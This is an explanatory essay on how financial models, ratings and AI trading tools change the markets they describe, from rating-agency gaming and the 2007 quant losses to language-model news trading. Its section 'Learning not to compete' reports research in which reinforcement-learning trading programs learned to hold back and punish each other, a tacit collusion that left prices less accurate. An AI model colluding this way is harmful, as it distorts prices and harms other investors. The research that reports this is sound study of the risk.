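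A model's users can also undermine it without any selling. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, rating agencies let banks download the software that rated packages of loans. Banks searched for the package with the highest yield that would still earn a top rating, which was usually the riskiest one. MacKenzie and Bamford report that default rates for securities backed by subprime mortgages were about 100 times higher than Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. The assumptions had been reasonable given experience with earlier securities, but banks then used the model to build securities unlike them.

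### The quant losses of August 2007

On Tuesday, August 7, 2007, several hedge funds that picked stocks by computer model began to lose money at an unprecedented rate, although the stock market as a whole hardly moved. These funds held long-short portfolios, which were supposed to protect them from general rises and falls. The losses continued through Thursday. On Friday, prices recovered much of what they had lost, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the rebound. Press reports put the funds' losses for the month so far at between 5 and 30 percent. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said his firm had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row.

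Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose that the losses began when one large fund or bank trading desk had to close its positions quickly, possibly to raise cash after losing money on mortgage-related investments. It sold the stocks it owned and bought back the ones it had shorted. Many other funds held similar positions, so they lost money too. Some of them cut their own positions to limit the damage, which spread the losses further.

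The researchers had no access to any fund's trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. Its position in stock *i* is

$$\omega_i = -\frac{1}{N}\,(R_i - R_m)$$

where *N* is the number of stocks, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the stock's return the day before and *R<sub>m</sub>* is the average return of all the stocks. If the average stock rose 1 percent and one company rose 3 percent, the strategy shorts that company in proportion to the two-point difference. The simulated strategy suffered similar losses in the same week. It had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier crisis among hedge funds.

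Khandani and Lo think the growth of these strategies in the years between explains the difference. Far more money had gone into them, and competition had reduced their profits, as it has for many published signals. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. If a fund borrows $2 for every $1 its clients invest, a strategy that earns 4 percent a year can return 12 percent to clients (ignoring interest), but a 10 percent loss becomes a 30 percent loss for them.

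The rebound on Friday is good evidence for their account. If forced trades had pushed prices away from their usual relationships, we would expect a recovery once those trades stopped. We would have no particular reason to expect one if the funds' forecasts had simply stopped working. The losses were also concentrated in funds with similar methods, which fits their account because those funds' holdings would have overlapped the most.

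Still, a simulation can't show who sold first or why, and the researchers call their paper an evolving case study and ask readers to be skeptical. They revised some of the details in a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011), which used transaction records and five other simulated strategies. They found signs that the unwinding had begun in July and continued until the end of the year. They also found a brief episode on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, a day before the worst losses. From August 8, traders who normally profit by standing ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn some of their money, which would have left forced sellers with fewer buyers.

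The funds' risk estimates failed more badly than their return forecasts. The risk estimates came from years when fewer funds held the same stocks, and McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that signals move together more once they are published.

### What separates the two outcomes

Some simple arithmetic shows how the same number of users can either steady a market or destabilize it. Suppose bad news lowers share prices by *x* percent. A model's users hold a fraction *a* of all shares and sell *s* percent of their holdings for every 1 percent fall. Each 1 percent of all shares sold lowers the price by another *M* percent. The first round of selling adds a further fall of *fx*, where *f* = *asM*, the second adds *f*²*x*, and so on. The total fall is

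$$\frac{x}{1 - f}$$

if *f* is between −1 and 1. Users who buy when prices fall have a negative *s*, which makes *f* negative and the total fall smaller. The portfolio insurer in the table above sells about 2 percent of its insured shares for each 1 percent fall, so its *s* is 2. If *M* is 5 (an invented figure), bad news worth 5 percent has these effects:

| Users' share of the market | Total fall if users sell (*s* = 2) | Total fall if users buy (*s* = −2) |
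|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8% | 25.0% | 2.8% |

Each additional user makes the market more fragile if users sell when prices fall, and more stable if they buy. In the selling case, *f* reaches 1 at 10 percent of the market, and the selling sustains itself until the users have nothing left to sell or other buyers step in. Spreading in the options market was stabilizing because traders bought options priced below the formula's value and sold those priced above it.

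Leverage can turn the second kind of user into the first. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its clients' money and borrows $300 million to hold $400 million of stocks. If the stocks fall 5 percent, the fund loses $20 million, leaving $80 million of its clients' money and $380 million of stocks. To return to a four-to-one ratio of stocks to clients' money, it must sell $60 million of stocks. A fund that starts with the same client money but a ratio of eight to one would have to sell $280 million after the same fall. A fund that keeps its ratio at *L* has an *s* of about *L* − 1, which is 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. A fund that doesn't borrow never has to sell for this reason.

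This is a likely explanation for August 2007. Many of the funds normally bought stocks that had fallen too far, which helped correct prices. Once their losses grew, they had to sell the same stocks at even lower prices. Options dealers, whose trades had helped make the Black-Scholes formula accurate, were in similar danger after the crash of 1987. The Federal Reserve had to intervene to save First Options, the largest of the firms that held options traders' deposits.

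According to MacKenzie and Bamford, the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees those trades, adopted models that predict frequent extreme price moves in order to make such moves less likely. The corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on an American exchange and requires deposits to cover possible losses. In 1999 and 2000, MacKenzie found that it was using a family of models, once promoted by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which extreme price moves are far more common than under the bell curve. Using these models leads the corporation to require larger deposits, which limit how much traders can borrow and so how much they have to sell after a loss.

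## How do companies, lenders and regulators react to prices and scores?

Investors who trade on a signal or a pricing formula mainly change prices. But prices and scores can also change the companies, borrowers and banks they describe. The hedge fund manager George Soros built a theory of markets around this idea in a 1987 book and restated it in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014).

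Soros says people think both to understand the world (the *cognitive function*) and to change it to their advantage (the *manipulative function*). Through the first, facts shape beliefs, and through the second, beliefs shape facts, a two-way loop he calls *reflexivity*. Saying "I love you," for example, may change how the listener feels, and the listener's response may then change how the speaker feels.

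In markets, the loop can start with a price that is wrong. Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $1 a share, and investors could earn 5 percent elsewhere, so each share is worth $20. Overexcited investors pay $50. The company issues another 100 shares at that price and invests the $5,000 at 5 percent. Its earnings rise from $100 to $350, or $1.75 a share, so each share is now worth $35. Selling shares at the mistaken price has raised their value toward that price, at the expense of whoever paid $50 for the new ones.

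Soros gives a similar account of the international debt crisis of 1982. During the 1970s, banks lent oil exporters' surplus dollars to countries such as Brazil. They judged how much a country could safely borrow by ratios such as its debt relative to its GDP. The banks treated these ratios as objective, but their own lending improved the ratios, which encouraged them to lend more. Then the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the lending boom collapsed.

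The loans probably didn't improve the ratios on their own. If a country's debt is 20 percent of its GDP, another dollar of debt improves the ratio only if it raises GDP by more than five dollars. Inflation and growth that would have happened anyway could account for much of the improvement.

Critics often complain that Soros's theory of reflexivity is hard to test. A commentary from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, calls reflexivity difficult or even impossible to model. Soros partly agrees, because a test requires repeating the same starting conditions and nobody can observe what all the participants are thinking. He concedes that his theory is pseudo-scientific by the standard of his teacher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He says the same of the efficient-market theory, which he opposes.

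He also cites his own investment record, but that is weak evidence, since he may have made money for reasons unrelated to the theory. More seriously, it is hard to think of a price history that would contradict the theory, because it allows feedback either to correct errors or to enlarge them, and allows any boom to end early.

*Reflexivity unpacked* divides Soros's theory of reflexivity into parts that other researchers had already studied separately, such as performativity and self-reinforcing feedback. It also argues that he neglects the shared stories that lead many investors to make the same mistake. Economists have made more progress by testing narrower claims about who reacts to a price and how.

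### Do share prices change what companies do?

A company's share price can affect its business even though the company receives nothing when investors trade its shares with each other. One explanation is that decision-makers learn from the price. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2011), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, review research on these effects and argue that economists should judge a price by how much it helps people make good decisions, not only by how well it forecasts a company's cash flows.

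A share price can be an accurate forecast without giving managers new information. Suppose a drug company's share price falls by exactly the right amount after a trial fails. The managers already knew about the failure, so they learn nothing from the price. If the price instead falls when they announce plans to buy a rival, investors may have noticed a problem with the deal that the managers missed.

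These effects are difficult to measure because causation runs in both directions. A low share price may attract a buyer who thinks they could run the company better, but the price rises as soon as investors expect a bid. A simple comparison of prices and takeovers can therefore make prices seem to have little effect on takeovers.

In a 2012 paper, Edmans, Goldstein and Wei Jiang used forced sales by mutual funds to estimate how share prices affect takeovers. When clients withdraw money, a fund has to sell shares, which can lower a company's share price for reasons unrelated to its business. Edmans and his colleagues estimated that a fall in valuation from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6 percent. However, Malcolm Wardlaw showed in 2020 that the usual measure of forced sales partly depends on the share's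 own return, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those sales as cleanly as researchers had thought. Low prices probably do attract buyers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Credit ratings that cause defaults

A credit rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, and it can also affect whether the borrower does. After a downgrade, lenders usually demand more interest. Some contracts include *rating triggers*, clauses that, for example, raise the interest rate when the rating falls. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5 percent of companies reported having them.

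Investors seem to respond to the rating itself as well as to the facts behind it. In April 1982, Moody's split its grades into finer ones, so a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a study of this change that found bond yields moved in the direction of the new labels.

In Manso's model, a company's cash flow varies at random, and its owners pay interest for as long as they think the company is worth keeping. A rating agency aims only to be accurate, so it gives each rating to companies whose chance of default falls within a certain range. A lower rating raises the company's interest bill, which leads the owners to stop paying sooner when business is bad. That makes default more likely, which can justify the lower rating.

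Suppose an agency gives a high rating to companies with less than a 5 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and a low rating to the rest. A company owes $100 million. With a high rating, it pays $5 million a year in interest and has a 4 percent chance of default. With a low rating, it pays $9 million and has a 12 percent chance. Either rating will be accurate if the agency chooses it, so the agency can't use accuracy to decide between them. In performative prediction terms, both ratings are stable.

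The choice among accurate ratings matters a lot to everyone else. Manso calculated the expected cost of bankruptcy for a hypothetical company that would lose 20 percent of its value if it went bankrupt. The cost was close to zero under the most lenient accurate ratings and about 10 percent of the value of the company's assets under the harshest accurate ones.

This result depends on how the company's cash flow behaves. In that example, cash flow tends to return to a long-run average. When Manso instead assumed that it follows the same kind of random path as share prices in the Black-Scholes formula, only one set of ratings was accurate. Feedback can therefore allow more than one accurate set of ratings, but it doesn't always.

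Where there is such a choice, a small shock can have a large effect. If bad news adds 1.5 percentage points to the company's chance of default, that chance rises from 4 to 5.5 percent under a high rating. The high rating is no longer accurate, so the agency has to downgrade the company, whose chance of default then jumps to 13.5 percent. Rating agencies call this kind of jump a *credit cliff*.

The agencies have struggled with this circularity. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's said it typically didn't count rating triggers against a company, because it made little sense to lower a rating on the grounds that the rating might be lowered. In 2004 it corrected this and accepted that a company's vulnerability to triggers could affect its rating. Moody's had already begun testing whether companies could survive if their triggers were activated.

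Manso objects that a company can fail such a test and still deserve a high rating. If the company would survive with a high rating and default with a low one, downgrading it causes the default that the test was meant to detect. He suggests that companies pay the agency a small fee for as long as they survive, which would give it a reason to choose the more lenient of two accurate ratings. The fee could also make the agency too lenient. Manso cites evidence that agencies gave overly favorable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities, whose business was valuable to them.

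More competition between agencies doesn't necessarily help either. If a loan's interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, one agency can make the other's high rating inaccurate by issuing a low one, so of the ratings that could be accurate, only the harshest remain accurate. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating, only the most lenient do. Both kinds of contract are common. Of 50 loan contracts with triggers in one sample that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 used the lowest and 8 used an average.

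### What if a regulator rescues every bank whose price falls?

A downgrade can make a gloomy forecast come true. A rescue prevents the predicted outcome, and if investors expect one, prices can fail to reveal the problem that made it necessary. This matters because American bank supervisors use market prices to judge the health of banks. Some economists have proposed requiring banks to issue bonds regularly, partly to give supervisors bond prices to watch.

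*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyzes what happens when traders know that someone will act on the price. Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and a rescue adds $20 to the value of each share. Traders know each bank's condition and expect the regulator to rescue those banks.

| Value of a share without a rescue | Will the regulator rescue the bank? | Share price |
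|---|---|---|
| $20 | Yes | $40 |
| $40 | Yes | $60 |
| $60 | No | $60 |
| $80 | No | $80 |

At a price of $60, or any other price from $50 to $70, the regulator can't tell whether the bank is healthy or whether it is in trouble and traders expect a rescue. The prices would be informative if the regulator didn't use them to decide whether to intervene.

A regulator that mechanically rescued every bank priced below $50 would do even worse. If traders expect a rescue for the bank worth $40, they pay $60, so the regulator does nothing and they have overpaid. If they expect no rescue, they pay $40, which triggers one. No price is consistent with the regulator's response to it. This is the same problem as the public forecast with no fixed point, and it again arises because the response jumps at a cutoff. Bond and colleagues suggest that in a real market, dealers might stop quoting prices for such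 a bank, because they would lose money whatever they quoted.

The regulator can tell apart banks with the same price if it has good information of its own. In the table, such banks differ in value by $20. If the examiners' estimates of a bank's value are always off by less than $10, an estimate can fit only one of the two. An estimate of $45, for example, fits the bank worth $40 but not the one worth $60. If the estimates can be off by $15, an estimate of $50 fits both, and the price doesn't help the regulator tell which bank it is.

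Bond and colleagues prove a general version of this. The regulator can act correctly in every case only if its largest possible error is less than half the gain from intervention at the cutoff. When the error is only slightly below that limit, a second outcome is possible, in which a regulator who watches share prices rescues some healthy banks. The result holds even though the model's traders know everything about the bank's condition. A regulator needs examiners to understand market prices, so prices are a poor replacement for examiners.

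The difficulty arises only when the action helps the security's owners. If the regulator closes weak banks and sells their assets cheaply, shareholders lose money. Traders then push the price of a weak bank even lower, so the regulator can easily tell it apart from a healthy one.

Bond and colleagues also suggest creating a security that pays out if the regulator intervenes. A contract that pays $1 if there is a rescue would trade at $1 for the bank worth $40 and at nothing for the bank worth $60. The regulator could then find a bank's underlying value by subtracting $20 times the contract's price from the share price.

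Random rescues could also work in principle. Suppose the regulator rescues every bank priced at $40 or less and none priced at $60 or more, and the chance of a rescue falls evenly in between, so a bank priced at $50 has an even chance. Shares worth $40 without a rescue then trade at $50, shares worth $50 trade at $55, and each price again corresponds to a single value. But a regulator who sees a price of $50 knows that the shares are worth $40 without a rescue, and would want to rescue the bank for certain. If traders expect it to do so, the price returns to $60. For random rescues to work, the regulator would have to commit to leaving some weak banks without help.

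All of this assumes that traders already know how the bank is doing. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, point out that when a government learns from prices, it can also weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A speculator who discovers that a bank's $60 shares are really worth $40 would normally profit by shorting them. But if her trades lead the regulator to rescue the bank, the shares stay at $60 and she earns nothing for her research.

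Central banks face a similar problem with inflation forecasts. Suppose inflation is heading for 5 percent, the target is 2 percent, and the central bank relies entirely on private forecasts. If forecasters predict 5 percent, the bank raises interest rates, inflation falls to 2 percent and the forecasters are wrong. If they predict 2 percent, the bank does nothing, inflation reaches 5 percent and they are also wrong. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that when a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, usually no set of expectations would turn out to be right.

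A weaker response allows a correct forecast, but also makes the forecast less informative. If the bank lowers inflation by *k* points for every point by which the forecast exceeds the target, the forecast that comes true is

$$2 + \frac{3}{1 + k}$$

percent. With *k* = 2, forecasters predict 3 percent, and the bank can work out that inflation would have reached 5 percent without its help. With *k* = 29, they predict 2.1 percent. The bank keeps inflation very close to its target, but a forecaster's slip of 0.1 points would now lead it to change inflation by 2.9 points. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that central banks can learn something from private forecasts but ultimately have to rely on their own model of the economy.

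### Lenders and the models that predicted default

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

American mortgage lending before the financial crisis is a well-documented example. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) distinguish between *hard information*, such as a credit score, and *soft information*, such as a loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose her job. A lender can show an investor a credit score, but it can't prove what its loan officer noticed. When lenders sell their loans to investors, a practice called *securitization*, they therefore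 have less reason to pay to collect soft information.

Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage. A lender that plans to keep the loans interviews all the applicants and turns down 20, including 10 who would have defaulted. Of the 80 who get loans, 4 default, a rate of 5 percent. A lender that plans to sell the loans lends to all 100 without interviews, and 14 default. The credit scores are no less accurate than before, but a model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict about 5 defaults among the second lender's 100 loans.

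Rajan and colleagues tested this on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold on grew from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. If lenders were ignoring soft information, hard information should have explained a growing share of the differences in interest rates. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3 percent of the variation in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006.

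The researchers then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common. The model used the borrower's credit score, the relative size of the loan, the interest rate, the type of mortgage and how fully the borrower had documented her finances. They used it to predict which later loans would default within two years.

The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the errors grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, while the model predicted about 6.1 percent. For loans made in 2006, the average error was 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model on all loans made up to 2005 reduced that error to 15.1 points, so updating it only partly corrected for the change.

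The main competing explanation, that house prices fell, accounts for only part of the model's error. Borrowers who run into trouble can often sell their homes to repay the loan while prices are rising, but not after a large fall. The model was already failing on loans made from 2001 to 2004, even though national house prices were still rising in the two years after those loans were made. When Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices in each state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known, about half of the error remained.

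The errors also fit their account. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans, about whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 onward, they were also larger for borrowers who provided little documentation. The researchers then fitted the model to poorly documented loans from the earliest years and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off. The average error was close to zero.

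The study had no data on how many loans each lender sold, so its evidence comes mainly from timing and from which borrowers the model misjudged. Other changes after 2000, such as more borrowers exaggerating their incomes, could have caused some of the same errors. Even so, the tests together make it likely that lenders' behavior accounts for a substantial part of the failure.

In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues describe a more active response by lenders. They had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other facts suggested the borrower was a poor risk. This is closer to how banks gamed the rating agencies' software.

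### Companies that write for machines

Companies can improve a score more easily by changing how they describe themselves than by changing their business. Public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports, and investors increasingly use computers to read them. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

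A simple program scores a report's tone by the percentage of its words that appear on a list of negative words. A 10,000-word report with 200 of these words scores 2 percent. A company that replaces 50 of them with milder words not on the list lowers the score to 1.5 percent without changing its business.

In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether companies adapt their reports to machine readers. They estimated a company's number of machine readers using automated downloads and the share of its stock held by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers produced reports that were easier for programs to process, and they avoided language that algorithms treat as negative.

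Such companies might have had better news to report, so the researchers used two changes in how machines read to test whether companies were writing for them. Many early programs had used a general dictionary that counted words such as "liability" as negative, although they are routine in accounting. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial reports. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the listed words after its publication. The researchers also examined the effect of Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account.

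Both events supported the idea that companies were responding to machine readers. The effect was also stronger among companies with more to gain from a better tone. The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole change to good news, since there is no reason for companies' fortunes to improve just when a new word list comes out. But automated downloads are only a rough measure of readership, because they don't show whether anyone traded on the results.

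Replacing negative words with milder ones works less well against language models than against word lists, because a language model can recognize bad news in mild language. But a company with access to a similar model can score its own draft before filing and revise it until the score improves.

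## What happens when many traders use similar AI models?

Investors use language models to read company reports and help decide what to buy. A handful of developers supply most of these models, so funds may reach the same conclusion at the same time without sharing research. Crowding could then begin much sooner than it did with academic signals, which took years to spread from journals to traders.

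### What do traders use AI for?

Most figures on AI adoption cover far more than trading. A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority included banks and insurers as well as investors. In that survey, 75 percent of firms said they were already using AI, but only 2 percent of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 91 percent of asset managers used AI or planned to, but that figure doesn't separate current users from those still planning.

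Language models fit most easily into research. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) lists tasks such as scoring the tone of news, extracting events from company filings, checking figures and summarizing long documents. A fund can turn the results into a trading signal, while people or separate software decide how much to trade. Fu recommends keeping research separate from placing orders.

Automatic trading is older than AI trading and mostly relies on simpler programs. Many of these only split a large order into small pieces to limit its price impact. As Meng and Chen point out, two funds that share such a program but make different forecasts don't crowd into the same trades. The common estimate that algorithms handle 60 to 80 percent of American share trading is therefore a poor guide to the use of AI.

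Some newer programs use *reinforcement learning*, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most. American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that works this way, according to *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025).

### Reading the news with ChatGPT

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Lopez-Lira and Tang tested whether a general-purpose language model could trade on headlines. The October 2025 version covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have memorized the price movements that followed.

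Researchers asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up pursuing a rival, Humana. A commercial scoring program rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

The researchers then bought the stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news. For news that came out overnight, GPT-4 got the direction of the portfolio's first price move right on 93 percent of days. Nobody could have profited from that move without seeing the news early. But prices kept drifting the same way after the market opened, and a portfolio that bought at the open and sold at the close earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before costs.

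Trading costs could easily wipe out this return. The portfolio traded about 190 percent of its value each day, so a cost of 0.20 percent for each purchase and later sale would take 0.38 percent a day. The strategy was still profitable at half that cost. The drift was much stronger in small stocks, which usually cost more to trade, and the largest third of companies showed no drift after bad news.

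The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The standard errors below are rough estimates that treat each day's return as independent.

| Period | Annual Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang consider this suggestive evidence that investors who adopted language models traded the drift away. The timing fits only part of the decline. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the largest drop came before almost anyone could have used either. However, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, was available from March 2022, and the paper cites a study that found that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. The decline from 2022 to 2024, when adoption was growing fastest, is only about 1.3 standard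 errors.

Their comparison of models suggests a better test. GPT-4 predicted the drift much better than GPT-3.5 for news about insiders' share dealings, but hardly better for dividend announcements. If traders with GPT-4 caused the decline, the drift should have shrunk most after March 2023 for topics where GPT-4 had a large advantage, such as insider dealings. If the market had become calmer or cheaper to trade, there would be no reason for the decline to be larger on those topics.

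Lopez-Lira has since said that the basic strategy has probably stopped working, according to i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*. That is plausible because anyone can copy the method by typing one question.

### A forecasting model that was retuned every week

A signal can also weaken because the model behind it goes out of date. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, partly controlled for this by retuning TimesFM every week on the latest 12 months of data. TimesFM is a large Google model that forecasts series of numbers in roughly the way a language model predicts words. Zhang used it to forecast prices one second ahead and simulated trading on the forecasts.

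The Sharpe ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, as did Zhang's estimate of the best ratio any version of the strategy could have achieved. Neither the release of TimesFM nor that of its successor produced a sudden change.

Zhang attributes the decline to the market absorbing what such models can predict. The lack of a break doesn't rule this out, because traders need time to adopt a model, and academic signals also seem to weaken gradually. But the decline had already begun when Google first described TimesFM publicly in October 2023, so its users can't have caused the early losses. Other traders with faster or better models could have caused them, as could a change in how prices move from second to second. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of forecast became less profitable, but it doesn't test whether adoption was the reason.

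The same paper contains some evidence that shared models lead to similar strategies. Zhang built many strategies on each of five pretrained models, varying details such as when to cut a loss, and did the same with older models trained from scratch. The strategies built on pretrained models clustered more tightly when plotted by risk and return. A single line relating return to risk explained 72 to 86 percent of the variation in their returns, compared with 17 to 47 percent for the older models.

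Funds with similar risk and return don't necessarily make similar trades. Two funds can both earn 10 percent a year with 15 percent volatility while one buys what the other sells.

### How long does a signal last?

Meng and Chen put adoption and similarity into one formula for a signal's *half-life*, the time it takes to lose half its return:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{N\varphi\rho a}{\lambda}$$

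Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra decay from AI traders. A fraction φ of the *N* institutions use AI, and *a* measures how aggressively they trade. The similarity of their forecasts, from 0 to 1, is ρ, and λ is price impact.

With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI traders, the half-life is 58 months. Meng and Chen set φ at 0.7 and the present half-life at 18 months, which requires δ to be about 0.0265. If price impact stayed the same, halving adoption would lengthen the half-life to 27 months, and universal adoption would shorten it to 14.

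They also model what happens when traders retrain on prices that their own trades have moved. A fitted model estimates the signal at only θ/(θ + δ) of its natural strength, or 31 percent with these numbers. This is a financial version of the retraining loop in performative prediction. In their model, new mispricings also keep appearing, so a signal keeps its strength until adoption passes a threshold. At twice the threshold, the variance of the signal falls to a quarter. Traders then move their money to the remaining signals, which lowers those signals' thresholds.

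None of this establishes that AI has shortened the life of real signals. The researchers put the 18-month figure into their model, so it can't be evidence for the model. They found that portfolios became 42 percent more alike from 2013 to 2024 in simulated data, tuned to resemble the holdings that institutions report to regulators. Their hedge fund returns are simulated too. They also counted AI-related terms in real company documents and found that the terms had become more than 50 times as frequent, but a fund can mention AI without trading on it.

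The role of ρ is also doubtful. In the formula, AI traders whose errors are unrelated don't speed up the decay. But in the paper's own equation for their combined orders, these traders still push the price toward its correct value, because they have all detected the same real pattern. Their shared knowledge should remove a mispricing whether or not they make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes are a separate problem because averaging the models' estimates does not cancel them. Suppose a share is worth $50 and each of 100 models misjudges it by a typical $5. If the errors are independent, the average estimate is typically off by only $0.50. If the models share some of their error, with ρ at the paper's value of 0.6, the average is typically off by about $3.03, and adding another thousand models would barely reduce that. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the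 same concern about market rules, which may work well when traders' errors are random but fail when traders run the same model and err together.

### Learning not to compete

Traders with accurate information can also correct prices too slowly because each of them holds back. Suppose two funds know that a share is worth $112 while everyone else expects $100, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy.

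| What the funds do | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 |
| Hold back | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 |
| One holds back, one cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

When the funds compete, their trading closes two-thirds of the $12 gap between price and value. When they hold back, it closes only half. A fund can gain $2,250 once by cheating, but it loses $4,000 if the other fund notices and competes fully for the next two rounds. Two people could agree to hold back, which would be illegal. Dou and colleagues asked whether two programs could arrive at the same arrangement without communicating.

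Their simulated market has two informed traders, a market maker who sets prices, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and *noise traders* who buy and sell at random. Each informed trader is a simple reinforcement-learning program with a table of scores, one for every combination of situation and trade size. The situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each trade, the program updates one score:

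$$\text{new score} = 0.99 \times \text{old score} + 0.01 \times (\text{profit} + 0.95 \times \text{best score in the next situation})$$

At first the programs trade at random. Over time they experiment less and choose the trade size with the highest score more often. They have no information about who else is trading, and each one maximizes only its own profit.

The programs ended up holding back across a wide range of conditions. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, they learned something close to a threat. Early on, large trades scored best, so both programs competed and their profits fell. Through occasional experiments, they then found that small trades paid better after a moderate price move. Small trades led to another moderate move, which reinforced the pattern. After a sharp price move, large trades still scored best, so both programs went back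 to competing for a while, which punished whichever one had traded too much.

Similar punishments have appeared between simulated sellers of goods. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers forced one pricing program to cut its price. The others retaliated temporarily and then gradually returned to high prices.

Heavy random trading makes such punishment impossible, because the programs can no longer tell from the price who traded too much. They still held back, because they tended to abandon large trades after unlucky runs. Suppose large trades are worth 10 points and small ones 9. If a lucky run raises a program's estimate for large trades to 13, it keeps making them until the estimate falls back to 10. If an unlucky run lowers the estimate to 7, the program switches to small trades and rarely tries large ones again, so the estimate is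 rarely corrected. Random trading affects the profits on large trades the most, so programs are most likely to abandon those. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity."

Under both mechanisms, when the programs held back more, pricing errors were larger, prices reflected less of what the traders knew, and trading without moving the price was harder. Holding back is another way a signal can come to fade slowly, because the programs leave part of a mispricing in place and keep earning from it, whereas crowded traders use it up quickly.

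In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion," asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. He has a point about the second mechanism, where the programs only behave in the same flawed way. The word matters legally because antitrust authorities usually look for communication or intent, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

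It is harder to know whether this happens in real markets. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which would be three years to more than 8,000 years at one trade per second during American market hours. Firms do train trading programs in simulations first, which removes the wait, but a program may not keep a habit it learned against one opponent when it faces a different one. Having more traders also weakens the effect. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study of more advanced learning programs in which collusion disappeared as the number of competing firms rose toward ten.

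A more realistic case is two large traders who both have to sell the same stock. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), two learning programs each had a large order to complete, and they settled on trading schedules that came close to the best joint outcome. The experiment couldn't establish whether a threat of punishment kept the programs on these schedules.

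### Do language models trade alike?

Traders can buy or sell together because they copy one another, which economists call *herding*, or because they draw the same conclusion from the same news. Language models could be good at avoiding herding and still be prone to trading alike because they interpret news the same way.

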